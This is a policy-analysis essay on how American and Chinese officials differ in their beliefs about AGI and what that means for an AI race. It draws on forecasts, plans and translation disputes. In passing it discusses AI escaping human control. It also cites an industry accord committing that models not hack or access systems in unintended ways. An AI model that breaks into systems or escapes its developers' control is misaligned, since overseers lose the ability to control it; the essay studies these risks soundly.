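# How the United States and China differ in their beliefs about AGI, and what the difference does to the AI race

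## What it means for two states to disagree about AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. American and Chinese companies lead the work towards it, and observers often say that the two governments expect different things from it. On the usual account, Washington races to AGI while Beijing puts today's AI to use in factories, hospitals and government offices. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a fellow at the think tank, said that people in China are "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take AI very seriously and want it everywhere but mostly do not organise the effort around reaching AGI. On the same programme R. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official, said that American labs were chasing the prize of AGI, while the Chinese government was working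 with Chinese labs to apply AI.

The account may well describe behaviour correctly, but it is loose about belief, because "believing in AGI" can mean several things. A government might expect AGI soon, expect the first country that has it to dominate the others, or expect to be that country. A government that seems uninterested might think AGI is far off, near but easy to copy, or out of its own reach because it lacks chips. These governments would react differently to the same news, so a rival would need to know which one it faced to predict its reaction.

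### Four beliefs

A timeline belief is the set of probabilities an actor assigns to AGI arriving in different years. An official who gives AGI by 2030 a 10 per cent chance and one who gives it 60 per cent can both truthfully say that it "could" come by then. The arrival may also be hard to date. Edelman thought one could already argue that some form of AGI exists, and he did not expect a formal announcement of it.

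An actor's decisiveness belief is its estimate of how large and lasting an advantage the first holder of AGI will gain. Strategists call the most extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines as superiority great enough for one actor to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically. The argument for expecting one starts from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better. Once AI does most of that research, human researchers no longer limit the pace, so the side with the better AI improves faster than its pursuers and a lead of a few months widens. The leader then uses its AI for cyberattack, missile defence and new weapons, until it can easily disarm its opponents.

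Each step is open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that a nuclear power's countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm it, even attempts by a superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). Other writers they cite expect spying to erase any lead before it brings much advantage.

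A danger belief is how likely an actor thinks it is that advanced AI will escape control or cause a disaster that harms all sides. Fear of what a rival would do with an obedient AGI is a decisiveness belief, although politicians can call both "AI risk". The two fears push policy in opposite directions, because a state that fears its rival wants to build AGI first, while one that fears AGI itself has reason to want nobody to build it yet.

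The remaining belief is a state's estimate of its own chance of winning. That estimate depends largely on compute, the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States restricts the export of advanced AI chips to China, and Chan judges that these controls slow Chinese training in the near term while pushing China to build its own chip industry. People disagree about how far ahead the United States is. Edelman said the lead is three, six or eighteen months, depending on whom one asks.

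Experts who agree on one of these beliefs already disagree on others. Amadori and colleagues sorted published statements into three doctrines. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence within years and think its makers can control it, so they expect the first maker to overpower everyone else. Adherents of the extinction doctrine largely share that timeline and estimate of AI's power, but they expect humanity to lose control, so they see no value in being first. Adherents of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over human tasks without changing the balance of power between states. Some of them even expect machines to do nearly all the work in the economy, which is close to AGI, but still deny that this would decide who rules.

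### Why the beliefs call for different policies

Suppose a state expects AGI in three years and expects any rival to match it six months later. It might expect this because methods leak and some companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. This state believes AGI is near but not decisive. It should prepare its power grid, firms and schools, but it has little reason to spend heavily on a six-month lead.

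A second state holds the opposite beliefs. It is sure that AGI will settle the balance of power, but not until about 2065. Chips bought for a crash programme today would be obsolete decades before then, so it sees universities and basic research as the better investment. Neither state is racing, and a foreign analyst might describe both as uninterested in AGI. But a sudden jump in AI capabilities would cause the second state to start racing, while the first would change little.

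A third state thinks AGI is near, decisive and quite likely to escape control. It should most want a restraint agreement, meaning a mutual, checkable limit on building or deploying the most capable AI. If it cannot get one, it has reason to race because it thinks AGI is near and decisive, and reason to hold back because it thinks AGI is likely to escape control. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in this position might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A state that shared the other beliefs but did not think AGI dangerous would race without facing this dilemma.

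A state's decision to race should also depend on how much extra effort would raise its chance of winning. If a state thinks AGI is near, decisive and safe, but has a tenth of its rival's compute, doubling its effort might raise its chance of coming first from 4 to 6 per cent. The same money might raise a closer competitor's chance from 45 to 60 per cent, even if both states value the prize equally. A state certain of victory also has little reason to hurry, because extra effort would barely change its chance. The weak state would do better to copy the leader, bargain for limits or grow rich on applications, so it would look sceptical of AGI even if it fully accepted the case for it.

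Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and adoption partly to government policy and partly to necessity, since chip controls and thinner finances make it nearly impossible for Chinese companies to match American compute. An applications-first strategy is therefore weak evidence, on its own, of doubt about AGI. A state could choose it because it thinks AGI is far off, because it doesn't think getting there first would be decisive, or because it thinks it is unlikely to win. If the reason is poor odds of winning, a large new supply of chips would change the strategy without changing anyone's beliefs about AGI.

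The beliefs are connected, which helps explain why people treat them as one. Someone who expects strong recursive self-improvement will tend to expect superintelligence soon after AGI and to think a small lead is decisive. Below, "believer" means the side that thinks AGI is near and decisive, and "doubter" means the side that does not. These terms describe roles in an argument, and neither always refers to the same country.

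### Beliefs about the rival's beliefs

All four are first-order beliefs, meaning beliefs about AI and one's own prospects with it. A second-order belief is a belief about what the other side believes. Either kind can be wrong while the other is right. For example, Washington could be right about when AGI will come but wrong about whether Beijing expects it.

A state's beliefs about what its rival believes can drive policy even when the state does not believe in AGI itself. Two states could each doubt that AGI will be decisive but think the other is convinced it will be. Each would expect the other to spend heavily on AGI, worry that its own doubts might be mistaken, and build a programme as insurance. Each would then take the other's programme as confirmation that the other believes in AGI. Rendall and colleagues raise a related concern about the present. They argue that China does not yet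 appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but may feel compelled to if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted.

A state that doubts AGI can also have good reason to fear one that believes in it. It may be confident that AGI cannot disarm its nuclear forces and still see that a rival that thinks otherwise could take greater risks in a crisis. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that states might fear a first strike enough to become quick to launch their own weapons, even if the fear were unfounded.

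### Whose belief counts

States do not have beliefs in the way that people do, so it makes sense to ask whose belief controls a particular decision. A head of government can order a national programme or sign a treaty. Security agencies shape what that leader thinks the rival is doing, often on evidence that nobody outside can check. Ministries write export rules and industrial plans. Executives at the companies, which own most of the resources needed to act in this field, decide how large a model to train next.

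These people need not agree. In the United States, a widely read scenario called *AI 2027* described AI taking over AI research in 2027, followed by catastrophe. According to the AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario by name, while Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having been misled after one of its creators moved his forecast to a later date. Mentioning a scenario is weak evidence of believing it, and Marcus is a partisan in the dispute, but the episode makes it hard to speak of one White House view. Companies and government are split in China too. *China is running multiple AI races* names Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than the American one.

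A government can therefore act as if it believed something that few of its officials believe, most simply by letting companies act on their own beliefs. American labs name AGI in their founding purposes, and they and their backers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. If officials only clear permits and hold off regulation, the result will look like a national race, whatever they privately expect.

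The language of a race is also useful to people who have other aims. Edelman thinks it is more an after-the-fact justification for US policy than its main motive. Ryan Hass, who hosted the discussion, noted that the Trump administration often uses it to explain its push for more energy production and fewer limits on AI companies. Rendall and colleagues write that some promoters of the race story probably believe it, while others may be inflating the threat from China, and that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. They compare this to earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and a stake in competition exaggerated foreign dangers.

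People who sincerely doubt that AGI is near can also support an AGI programme as insurance. An official who sees a one-in-ten chance of decisive AGI within five years may still vote for the programme if the loss from coming second would be enormous. Observers therefore can't tell from the budget alone whether an official who supported it is certain that AGI is coming or thinks it unlikely.

A state can also hold a belief about AGI without acting on it. Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, for instance by allowing conditional exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Beijing then limited imports of those chips to favour its domestic industry, according to Brookings. Presumably neither government would have made these choices if it thought the next few months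 would decide the course of the century.

### Why well-informed people disagree

Expert forecasts for AGI range from a few years to a few decades. If two governments differ by as much, that is little evidence that one of them is ignorant or driven by ideology.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, is at the short end of the range of timelines. In November 2026, its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecast was based on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic, a leading American lab, was about twice its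 historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The longest forecasts come from a survey of April and May 2026, reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The median expert placed AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong forecasting record, in 2047. Both dates assume that most of the institute's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median estimate of the chance of that was 80 per cent. On that assumption, the experts' median forecasts were a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying by 80 per cent gives an overall chance of about 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050, though this is only rough with medians.

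The definition is also demanding. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

Part of the gap exists because the two forecasts are about different things. The first is about AI research inside a company, and the second is about every desk job in the economy plus agreement among the panelists. One person could accept both, but only by supposing that AI would match the best AI researchers in 2027 and then take two decades to master accountancy and law. That would be strange if recursive self-improvement is strong, but less so if it is weak, so the real disagreement is probably about how strong it is.

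Forecasters who expected faster AI progress have recently been more accurate. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, experts underestimated it somewhat, and company leaders overestimated it only slightly. The panel shows signs of underestimating progress too. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. METR had already measured a model at just over three hours before the survey closed.

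However, Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests overstate AI's abilities because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can grade. He finds that data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally point to far shorter tasks, and that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the popular extrapolations predict. The two camps are partly looking at different companies, since the METR estimate that changed the AI Futures group's view concerned Anthropic, while Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable detail.

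Even sympathetic readers do not fully accept the AI Futures forecast. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, and warns that people who argue about "timelines" often have different milestones in mind. The group has also changed its own forecasts considerably. Late in 2025, Marcus was celebrating because the group had pushed its dates back. By April, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in November the whole group settled on 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. A government that took its timeline from these forecasters would have changed policy twice in a year. The Chinese government would also have had less evidence to work with, since much of it is held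 within American companies.

Beliefs about AGI's danger have even less evidence to constrain them. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that published estimates of the chance of AI-caused extinction come from no validated model or method. If so, two governments can study the same literature and end up with very different fears. Unreliable estimates don't show that the danger is small, and Rendall and colleagues reply to a similar dismissal that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Beliefs about whether AGI would be decisive are harder still to check. Forecasters can compare a timeline with test results within months, but no state has yet held a lead in AGI and tried to turn it into power over another.

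## What Washington says and does about AGI

People who say the US government is racing to AGI often point to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China and recommend laws. In November 2024 the commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, reported that this was the top one of its 32 recommendations. The commissioners used AGI to mean systems that are at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". They also wanted the government to have broad authority to sign multiyear contracts for the work.

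Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, expressed a decisiveness belief when he told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. The commission probably also expected AGI fairly soon, since a crash programme makes little sense unless AGI is within reach. But the commission can only advise, so its call for a race doesn't show that the people who control budgets agreed.

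By 2026 the commission had shifted its emphasis away from AGI. None of the ten chapter titles in USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) mentions it. The two technology chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to trained models. In August, vice chair Mike Kuiken had called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The commission worried that China is collecting data from factories and elsewhere in the physical world that can't be scraped from the internet and would help it build robots and self-driving cars. The commissioners may still want an AGI programme, but Kuiken's remark suggests that it is no longer their first priority.

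### What officials expected

President Biden issued his main directive on AI and national security, *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2024), in October 2024, a month before the commission's call. He told agencies to use AI for national security and to promote its safety. He also wanted them to build international governance of AI, an aim his successor would reject.

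Some of Biden's officials did expect something like AGI soon. Ben Buchanan, his adviser on AI, told Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* in March 2025 that extraordinarily capable systems were likely within a couple of years, probably during Trump's term. He disliked the term AGI but thought it would fit them. Jake Sullivan, the departing national security adviser, told Axios in January 2025 that the next few years would determine whether AI led to catastrophe and whether America or China prevailed. Sullivan was expressing both a danger belief and something close to a decisiveness belief. Both men spoke as they were leaving government or afterwards, so their remarks are better evidence of what they thought than of what the government had decided.

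Two of Trump's advisers took nearly the opposite view. In a post on X in August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off to AGI had been wrong. He argued that the leading models were performing at similar levels, whereas forecasters had expected one model to improve itself and leave the rest behind. Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who Marcus said was angry about *AI 2027*, wrote that month that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction.

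Sacks argues partly that if several companies stay close together, none will gain a lead large enough to dominate the others, however good the models become. New evidence could overturn that argument, and the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic came after he made it. Both advisers may have changed their minds since. Still, in the summer of 2025, two of the people closest to US policy on AI were publicly denying that AGI was about to arrive, while the White House was telling Americans that they had to win an AI race.

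### What the government wants to win

In July 2025, the administration published its AI Action Plan with "Winning the Race" in the title. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the plan as part of the evidence that political actors have come to favour racing. But the paper's definition of racing gives a reason to doubt that the plan is about AGI. It defines a state as racing to AGI if the goal of getting there before others is the primary driver of its decisions about frontier AI. The paper adds that a race needs a clearly defined finish, which is why people don't speak of a GDP race, and that the finish in a race to AGI is a decisive strategic advantage.

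America's AI Action Plan says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. A country can lead that contest for decades without it ending. On the day of the plan's release, Trump also ordered a programme to help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and applications. An official who expected the first AGI to settle the balance of power within a few years would have less reason to care whether other governments used American AI in the meantime, although export sales do help pay for new data centres.

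Much of the government's other work on AI promotes diffusion, the spread of existing systems through firms and public offices. In April 2025 the White House issued new rules to speed up adoption by federal agencies, and one official blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for a widening gap (White House, 2025). In June 2026 Trump also told national security agencies to adopt AI faster. His order of 29 September creating America.gov, a website where people can ask questions about public services in plain language, is part of the same effort. These measures closely resemble the approach observers attribute to China.

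The armed forces have gone further in claiming that AI will change the balance of power. In the Pentagon's AI strategy, which WISPRO's *Memorandum* reproduces in part, officials predict that AI-enabled warfare will "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". They expect a large advantage from many military uses of AI over those ten years, a view that someone who thinks AGI is impossible could also hold.

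Congress is also worried about market share. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models, which American firms already use widely because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. The committee's main fear was dependence on Chinese software. The chairmen compared the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which became embedded in American networks before Washington reacted. They also accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, which a believer in AGI would find more alarming because it affects how long an American lead could last.

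Chip controls are the policy that best fits a race to AGI because they slow a rival's training, but they also fit ordinary military rivalry. UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026) reports that the USCC complained in 2026 that China's army wanted advanced Nvidia chips for military AI. That same week, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from using such chips remotely through data centres in countries like Malaysia. Washington had earlier loosened the controls by allowing some H200 sales to China. It did not accompany either move with a public forecast of when AGI would arrive.

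### "Super intelligence"

In September 2026 Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues quote this line along with his claim that America was leading China and everyone else. This is a blunt statement of the belief that winning the AI race is decisive. But Trump was talking about AI in general, not AGI specifically, and he did not explain what winning would mean.

On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that US documents would use "super" in place of "artificial", and a week later he signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever the law allows. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than humans, so readers could take the order as an announcement that such systems exist or soon will.

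Some of Trump's language supports that reading. In the order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, he wrote that frontier systems increasingly represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". On 19 November he told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States was "the world leader in superintelligence", which he called the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution. He added that "we just invented SI", according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

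But the order gives SI exactly the same scope that federal law already gave AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that this scope covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A program that recommends films would probably qualify. By this definition, the United States has had SI for decades, and a claim to lead the world in it implies nothing about AGI.

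MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* quotes Trump's explanation for the change: "We don't want to hear artificial because it's not artificial." He also had a political reason to want a better name. The *Hindustan Times* article cites a poll in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called the new term "just marketing".

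Trump also speaks of SI as something Americans already have. If he meant the term as researchers do, the United States would have won the race, and he would presumably be talking about what to do with the victory. At APEC he talked about growth and trade deals. The term is therefore best read as a label for existing AI. His use of it expresses enthusiasm about the importance of AI, but doesn't indicate when he expects AGI or whether he expects it at all.

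The official meaning of SI could change. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition. If he proposes a threshold, such as performance above human experts across most fields, agencies will have to decide which systems meet it, and using the term will begin to imply a claim about AGI. If he keeps the present scope, SI will remain another name for AI. Until he proposes a definition, foreign analysts who assume that official American texts use the term as researchers do will think Washington is claiming much more than it is.

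### Rules and the accord

Trump's rejection of international limits is clearer than his view of AGI. At APEC he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation" instead of "globalist regulation", which would mean he also objected to strict domestic rules. IANS also noted that the pool's excerpts contained no new order, bill or rule to withdraw. In September, Kratsios had similarly argued to the UN Security Council against new international bodies that might constrain innovation.

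A government would refuse limits on AI if it were racing to AGI, but also if it thought AI was a profitable industry with exaggerated risks. Trump told the APEC leaders that the technology was "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", which sounds more like the second. If he thought AGI was quite likely to escape control, and was racing anyway for fear of China, he would have little reason to say this except to reassure voters.

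Trump's administration has nevertheless taken some precautions. On 2 June 2026 he issued an order asking companies to submit advanced models voluntarily for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* interprets the order and the June memorandum on national security as a shift towards caution by an administration still struggling to settle its policy.

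On 29 September, the day he renamed AI, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator is to assess the same controls independently, and a board committee is to receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

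The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and creates no legal duty. The companies choose their own auditors and, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, have no common testing method. The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

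The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the companies also promised to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". A model that breaks into a computer unasked is outside its developer's control, at least briefly, and by signing, Trump accepted that this is a real problem. Signing did not commit him to the view that AI might permanently escape human control, and a voluntary audit would be a strangely weak response if he thought that likely. The accord also doesn't limit how capable a model may be, so it is not a restraint agreement even among American companies.

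### Whose beliefs these are

The leaders of the laboratories have been far more specific. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could come "as early as 2026", Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company was confident it knew how to build AGI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put human-level AI "probably three to five years away". Altman and Amodei have also argued that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting AGI before authoritarian states do, which assumes that it matters a great deal who gets it first. Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale lists "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). These executives have commercial reasons to promote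 AGI, but those reasons don't easily explain warning investors about extinction.

Of the four beliefs, the government most clearly holds that America is ahead and can win. Trump says so constantly, though the House committee's fear of cheap Chinese models suggests that Congress is less sure. The government also believes that leading in AI brings large economic and military advantages. This is a much weaker claim than that the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, which the USCC came close to endorsing in 2024 and Sacks argued against in 2025. The government does see danger in AI, but its concern is limited and covers misuse and misbehaving models more clearly than a permanent loss of control. Some members of Congress are much more alarmed. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, with penalties like those for illegally building nuclear weapons.

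The evidence is weakest that Washington holds a particular belief about when AGI will arrive. Buchanan expected it within a few years and Krishnan thought that idea was harmful, but officials could agree with either of them and still support the Action Plan's stated aim, the renaming order and the accord. People who say "Washington" is focused on AGI are therefore mostly describing companies in San Francisco and the commission's 2024 report. The government does support those companies by resisting regulation and promoting their exports, but it would do the same for an ordinary industry that it considered strategically important.

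## What Beijing says and does about AGI

In China, as in the United States, company leaders talk about AGI far more openly than officials do. But the Chinese government publishes long-range plans, and ministries and local governments take their priorities from the wording of these plans. Four central documents issued since 2017 bear on AGI. Analysts who have read them disagree about whether China is seriously pursuing AGI, partly because they translate one phrase differently.

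### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. The plan's many research topics included mathematical models and theories of 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), the phrase often translated as AGI. According to *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026), this was the plan's only reference to it.

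The Communist Party's top leaders took up the phrase in April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared. The Politburo met under Xi Jinping and, according to the official summary, told officials to attach importance to developing 通用人工智能. The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, then explained the term to its readers, contrasting specialised AI, which can do only particular tasks, with general AI, which can use what it has learned to solve new problems.

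Two years later, the leadership emphasized applications. Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that AI was a strategic technology leading a new industrial revolution, but he did not mention AGI. The official headline, which Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) included in a reading list for its party branches, called for self-reliance and an emphasis on applications.

The State Council's AI Plus plan followed in August 2025 and set out how AI should spread through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Arcesati writes in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that the plan aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. She thinks the targets serve as guidance for officials and firms on where to put their effort, rather than as quotas. Chan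 found no direct reference to AGI in the plan.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, runs to 2030. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, the economist Martin Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. The plan mentions AGI in one clause, which the writer Johanna Costigan translates as encouraging "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's work report for 2026, published the same month, does not mention AGI. Costigan infers that officials see AGI as a goal for later years. An annual report leaves out most basic research, so the omission is not strong evidence of doubt about AGI, but it suggests that the government saw no need to prepare for AGI within the year.

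### The dispute over 通用人工智能

Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, translates the same clause as a call to explore "the development of artificial general intelligence". If he is right, China's leaders have said human-level AI is worth pursuing, but if Costigan is right, they may only want systems that can do many jobs.

The argument for translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" starts from the word 通用, which means "for general use". Costigan says the Chinese phrase describes how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions of AGI usually compare the system with human intelligence. Officials do use 通用 in this practical sense. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both 通用 large models and industry-specific ones, where the word can only mean "general-purpose". Chan adds that the city of Beijing's 2023 measures to promote 通用人工智能 offered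 support for computing, data, models and applications, much as any AI policy would.

William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reject this argument. They told Kuo in an interview for *The Diplomat* that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese term for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese term.

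Their evidence is convincing about what scientists mean by 通用人工智能. For example, an essay on the website of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research says that ChatGPT showed the way to 通用人工智能, which might still be ten or even twenty years away. This would make little sense if the phrase meant a versatile chatbot, since ChatGPT already was one. But party officials may use the phrase more loosely than scientists do, and thousands of documents by many kinds of author can't show what the drafters of one clause meant.

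The *People's Daily* explanation supports both sides. Chan cites it because it contrasts general AI with specialised AI, but the newspaper wrote that general AI is "also known as strong AI" and can generalise as people do, which is close to the American idea. Its example was a system that combines text, images and speech and applies what it has learned to a new task. Several models on sale in 2026 can do that to some degree.

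The date of the clause probably supports Triolo's translation. By March 2026 Chinese companies were already selling models that could write, program and interpret images, so officials would hardly have needed to explore paths towards AI that was merely general-purpose. They more likely meant something that did not exist yet, though perhaps not AI as capable as a human in most cognitive work.

Even the stronger translation would show only that officials think AGI is possible and worth researching. A government could include the same clause even if it didn't expect AGI until 2050 and thought everyone would copy it within a year.

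### Is China racing?

Chan argues that China's government is not racing to AGI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* makes the same case and calls the story of a US-China race powerful but misleading. Chan says the government isn't racing because Chinese policymakers are unsure that current methods lead to AGI, don't expect the first country to win everything, and see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. He notes that nobody "won" the internet, and that "AI Plus" resembles "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread the internet through the economy.

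Some Chinese experts describe the competition in a similar way. *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防* (Ma, 2026) reports a talk in which Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, called AI rivalry a marathon with a blurred finishing line. He said the winner would be the country that spreads AI most efficiently, not the one that makes a breakthrough. His view directly contradicts the idea that AGI would be decisive, although a speech at a cybersecurity conference is not government policy.

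Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai foreign-policy scholar, takes AGI more seriously but reaches a similar conclusion in *A Comparative Study of the Divergent Paths to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He thinks AGI could reshape economies and the balance of power between states, and that nobody can predict when it will come. He writes that China treats AGI as a capability to build into national development, while American policy treats it as the ultimate goal of innovation. He also says that China's strategic documents "do not explicitly employ the concept of AGI", although the five-year plan had used the disputed phrase three months earlier. Either he doesn't read the phrase as AGI or he thought one clause too minor to count.

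China could be hiding an AGI programme. Chan argues against this by noting that officials use the term openly, that Beijing and Chongqing have public institutes for general AI, and that a government hiding such a programme would probably stop company leaders from talking about AGI. These points are fairly weak evidence, because a state can discuss research in public while concealing its largest project. His case rests more on China's actions, such as its caution about importing American chips.

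*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, takes almost the opposite view. It argues that the party wants both breakthroughs and diffusion, and expects each to support the other. Applications bring growth and political support, while breakthroughs free China from foreign technology and open the way to AGI. On this view, China's promotion of applications does not show that it neglects AGI.

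Jamestown's best evidence is that the Chinese state has been paying for research under the name of general AI for years. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The city's 2023 measures called for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and the national plan used almost the same wording three years later. Anhui province had a three-year action plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition that drew more than 300 teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a centre for AGI software in 2024. By April 2025 Shanghai had a programme covering embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

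The evidence that AGI is central to national strategy is weaker. Local governments have reasons to adopt whatever label the central government favours. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer describes how they rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard to demand. The AI Plus plan's targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035, which Jamestown links to AGI, are for the wide use of AI, and officials could meet all three without any model becoming more capable. Jamestown also counts the industry ministry's instruction about general and industry-specific models as a sign that AGI had entered industrial policy, although 通用 ("general") has its ordinary meaning there.

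One of Jamestown's translations makes Xi sound more convinced that AGI would be decisive than he was. It has him telling the Politburo in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese words, 占领先机、赢得优势, refer to an early opportunity, not a decisive one. Jamestown later translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi wanted China to move early and get ahead in AI, which a leader could also say about an industry such as electric cars.

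Hannas and Chang, by contrast, told Kuo that there are "major divergences" between Chinese and Western approaches to AI, but that both sides are "talking the same endgame". China may therefore be pursuing AGI by routes that look unimpressive to someone who watches only large language models. The most prominent of these routes is embodied AI, in which a system learns by acting through a robot or a simulated body. Triolo notes that the five-year plan puts embodied intelligence on the same level as quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

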